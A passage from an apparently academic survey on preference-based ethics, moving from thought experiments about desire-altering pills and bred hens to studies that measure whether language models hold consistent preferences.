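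One way to avoid this result is to say that satisfying a preference someone already has is good for him, but creating a new preference and satisfying it is not. Suppose Arneson's present desires would bring him 70 units of satisfaction and the desires created by the pill would bring him 90. On this view, the 90 units give him no reason to take the pill, and losing the 70 is a reason not to. But once he has taken it, his desire for television is one he already has. The same reasoning would count against giving him an antidote, so what is best for him depends on whether someone has already given him the pill without his knowledge.

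The pill would end his love for Sam but leave his basic preferences in place. He would still want to stay alive, avoid injury and have some kind of company, and he might get all of these. A guardian who cared only about basic preferences would therefore not object to the pill.

Margo's disease has changed her desires much as the pill would. But withholding antibiotics, unlike giving an antidote, would not make her love independence again.

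Breeding could have a similar effect on animals. If a farmer bred hens that didn't mind crowding, no hen would lose a desire she already had, so the objection to the pill wouldn't apply. Someone who thinks such breeding would still be bad for the hens has to say that space can be good for a hen who doesn't want it.

### Language models

*Use preferences and agency for ethics, not sentience* also holds that it seems wrong to make another being's preferences stronger or weaker. It gives moral value to anything with both preferences and agency, which it defines as the ability to bring about what one prefers in a variety of situations. This includes microbes but not rocks. AI assistants are a borderline case because they can do many things, but mostly do what their users want. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) tested whether several of Anthropic's models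 had consistent preferences. The models could explore four virtual rooms. One had messages about topics they had said they liked, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. Tagliabue and Dung then added costs and rewards. The models generally chose what they had said they liked, though the match was closer in some models and conditions than in others. But their answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the same questions were worded differently.

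Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five ways. Three models gave too few usable answers to include in the main analysis. Among the rest, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on how Hung asked. In simulated data where the method made no difference, the figure was rarely above 36.5%. Hung didn't run a planned test in which choosing an outcome meant giving something up. The 87.6% also covers only differences between models, so it doesn't rule out preferences that they share. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found some shared preferences by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. For example, nearly all preferred questions like the ones they wrote about when free to write anything.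 Several models' choices also depended heavily on the order of the options, so Wang and colleagues had to correct for this before estimating the models' preferences.
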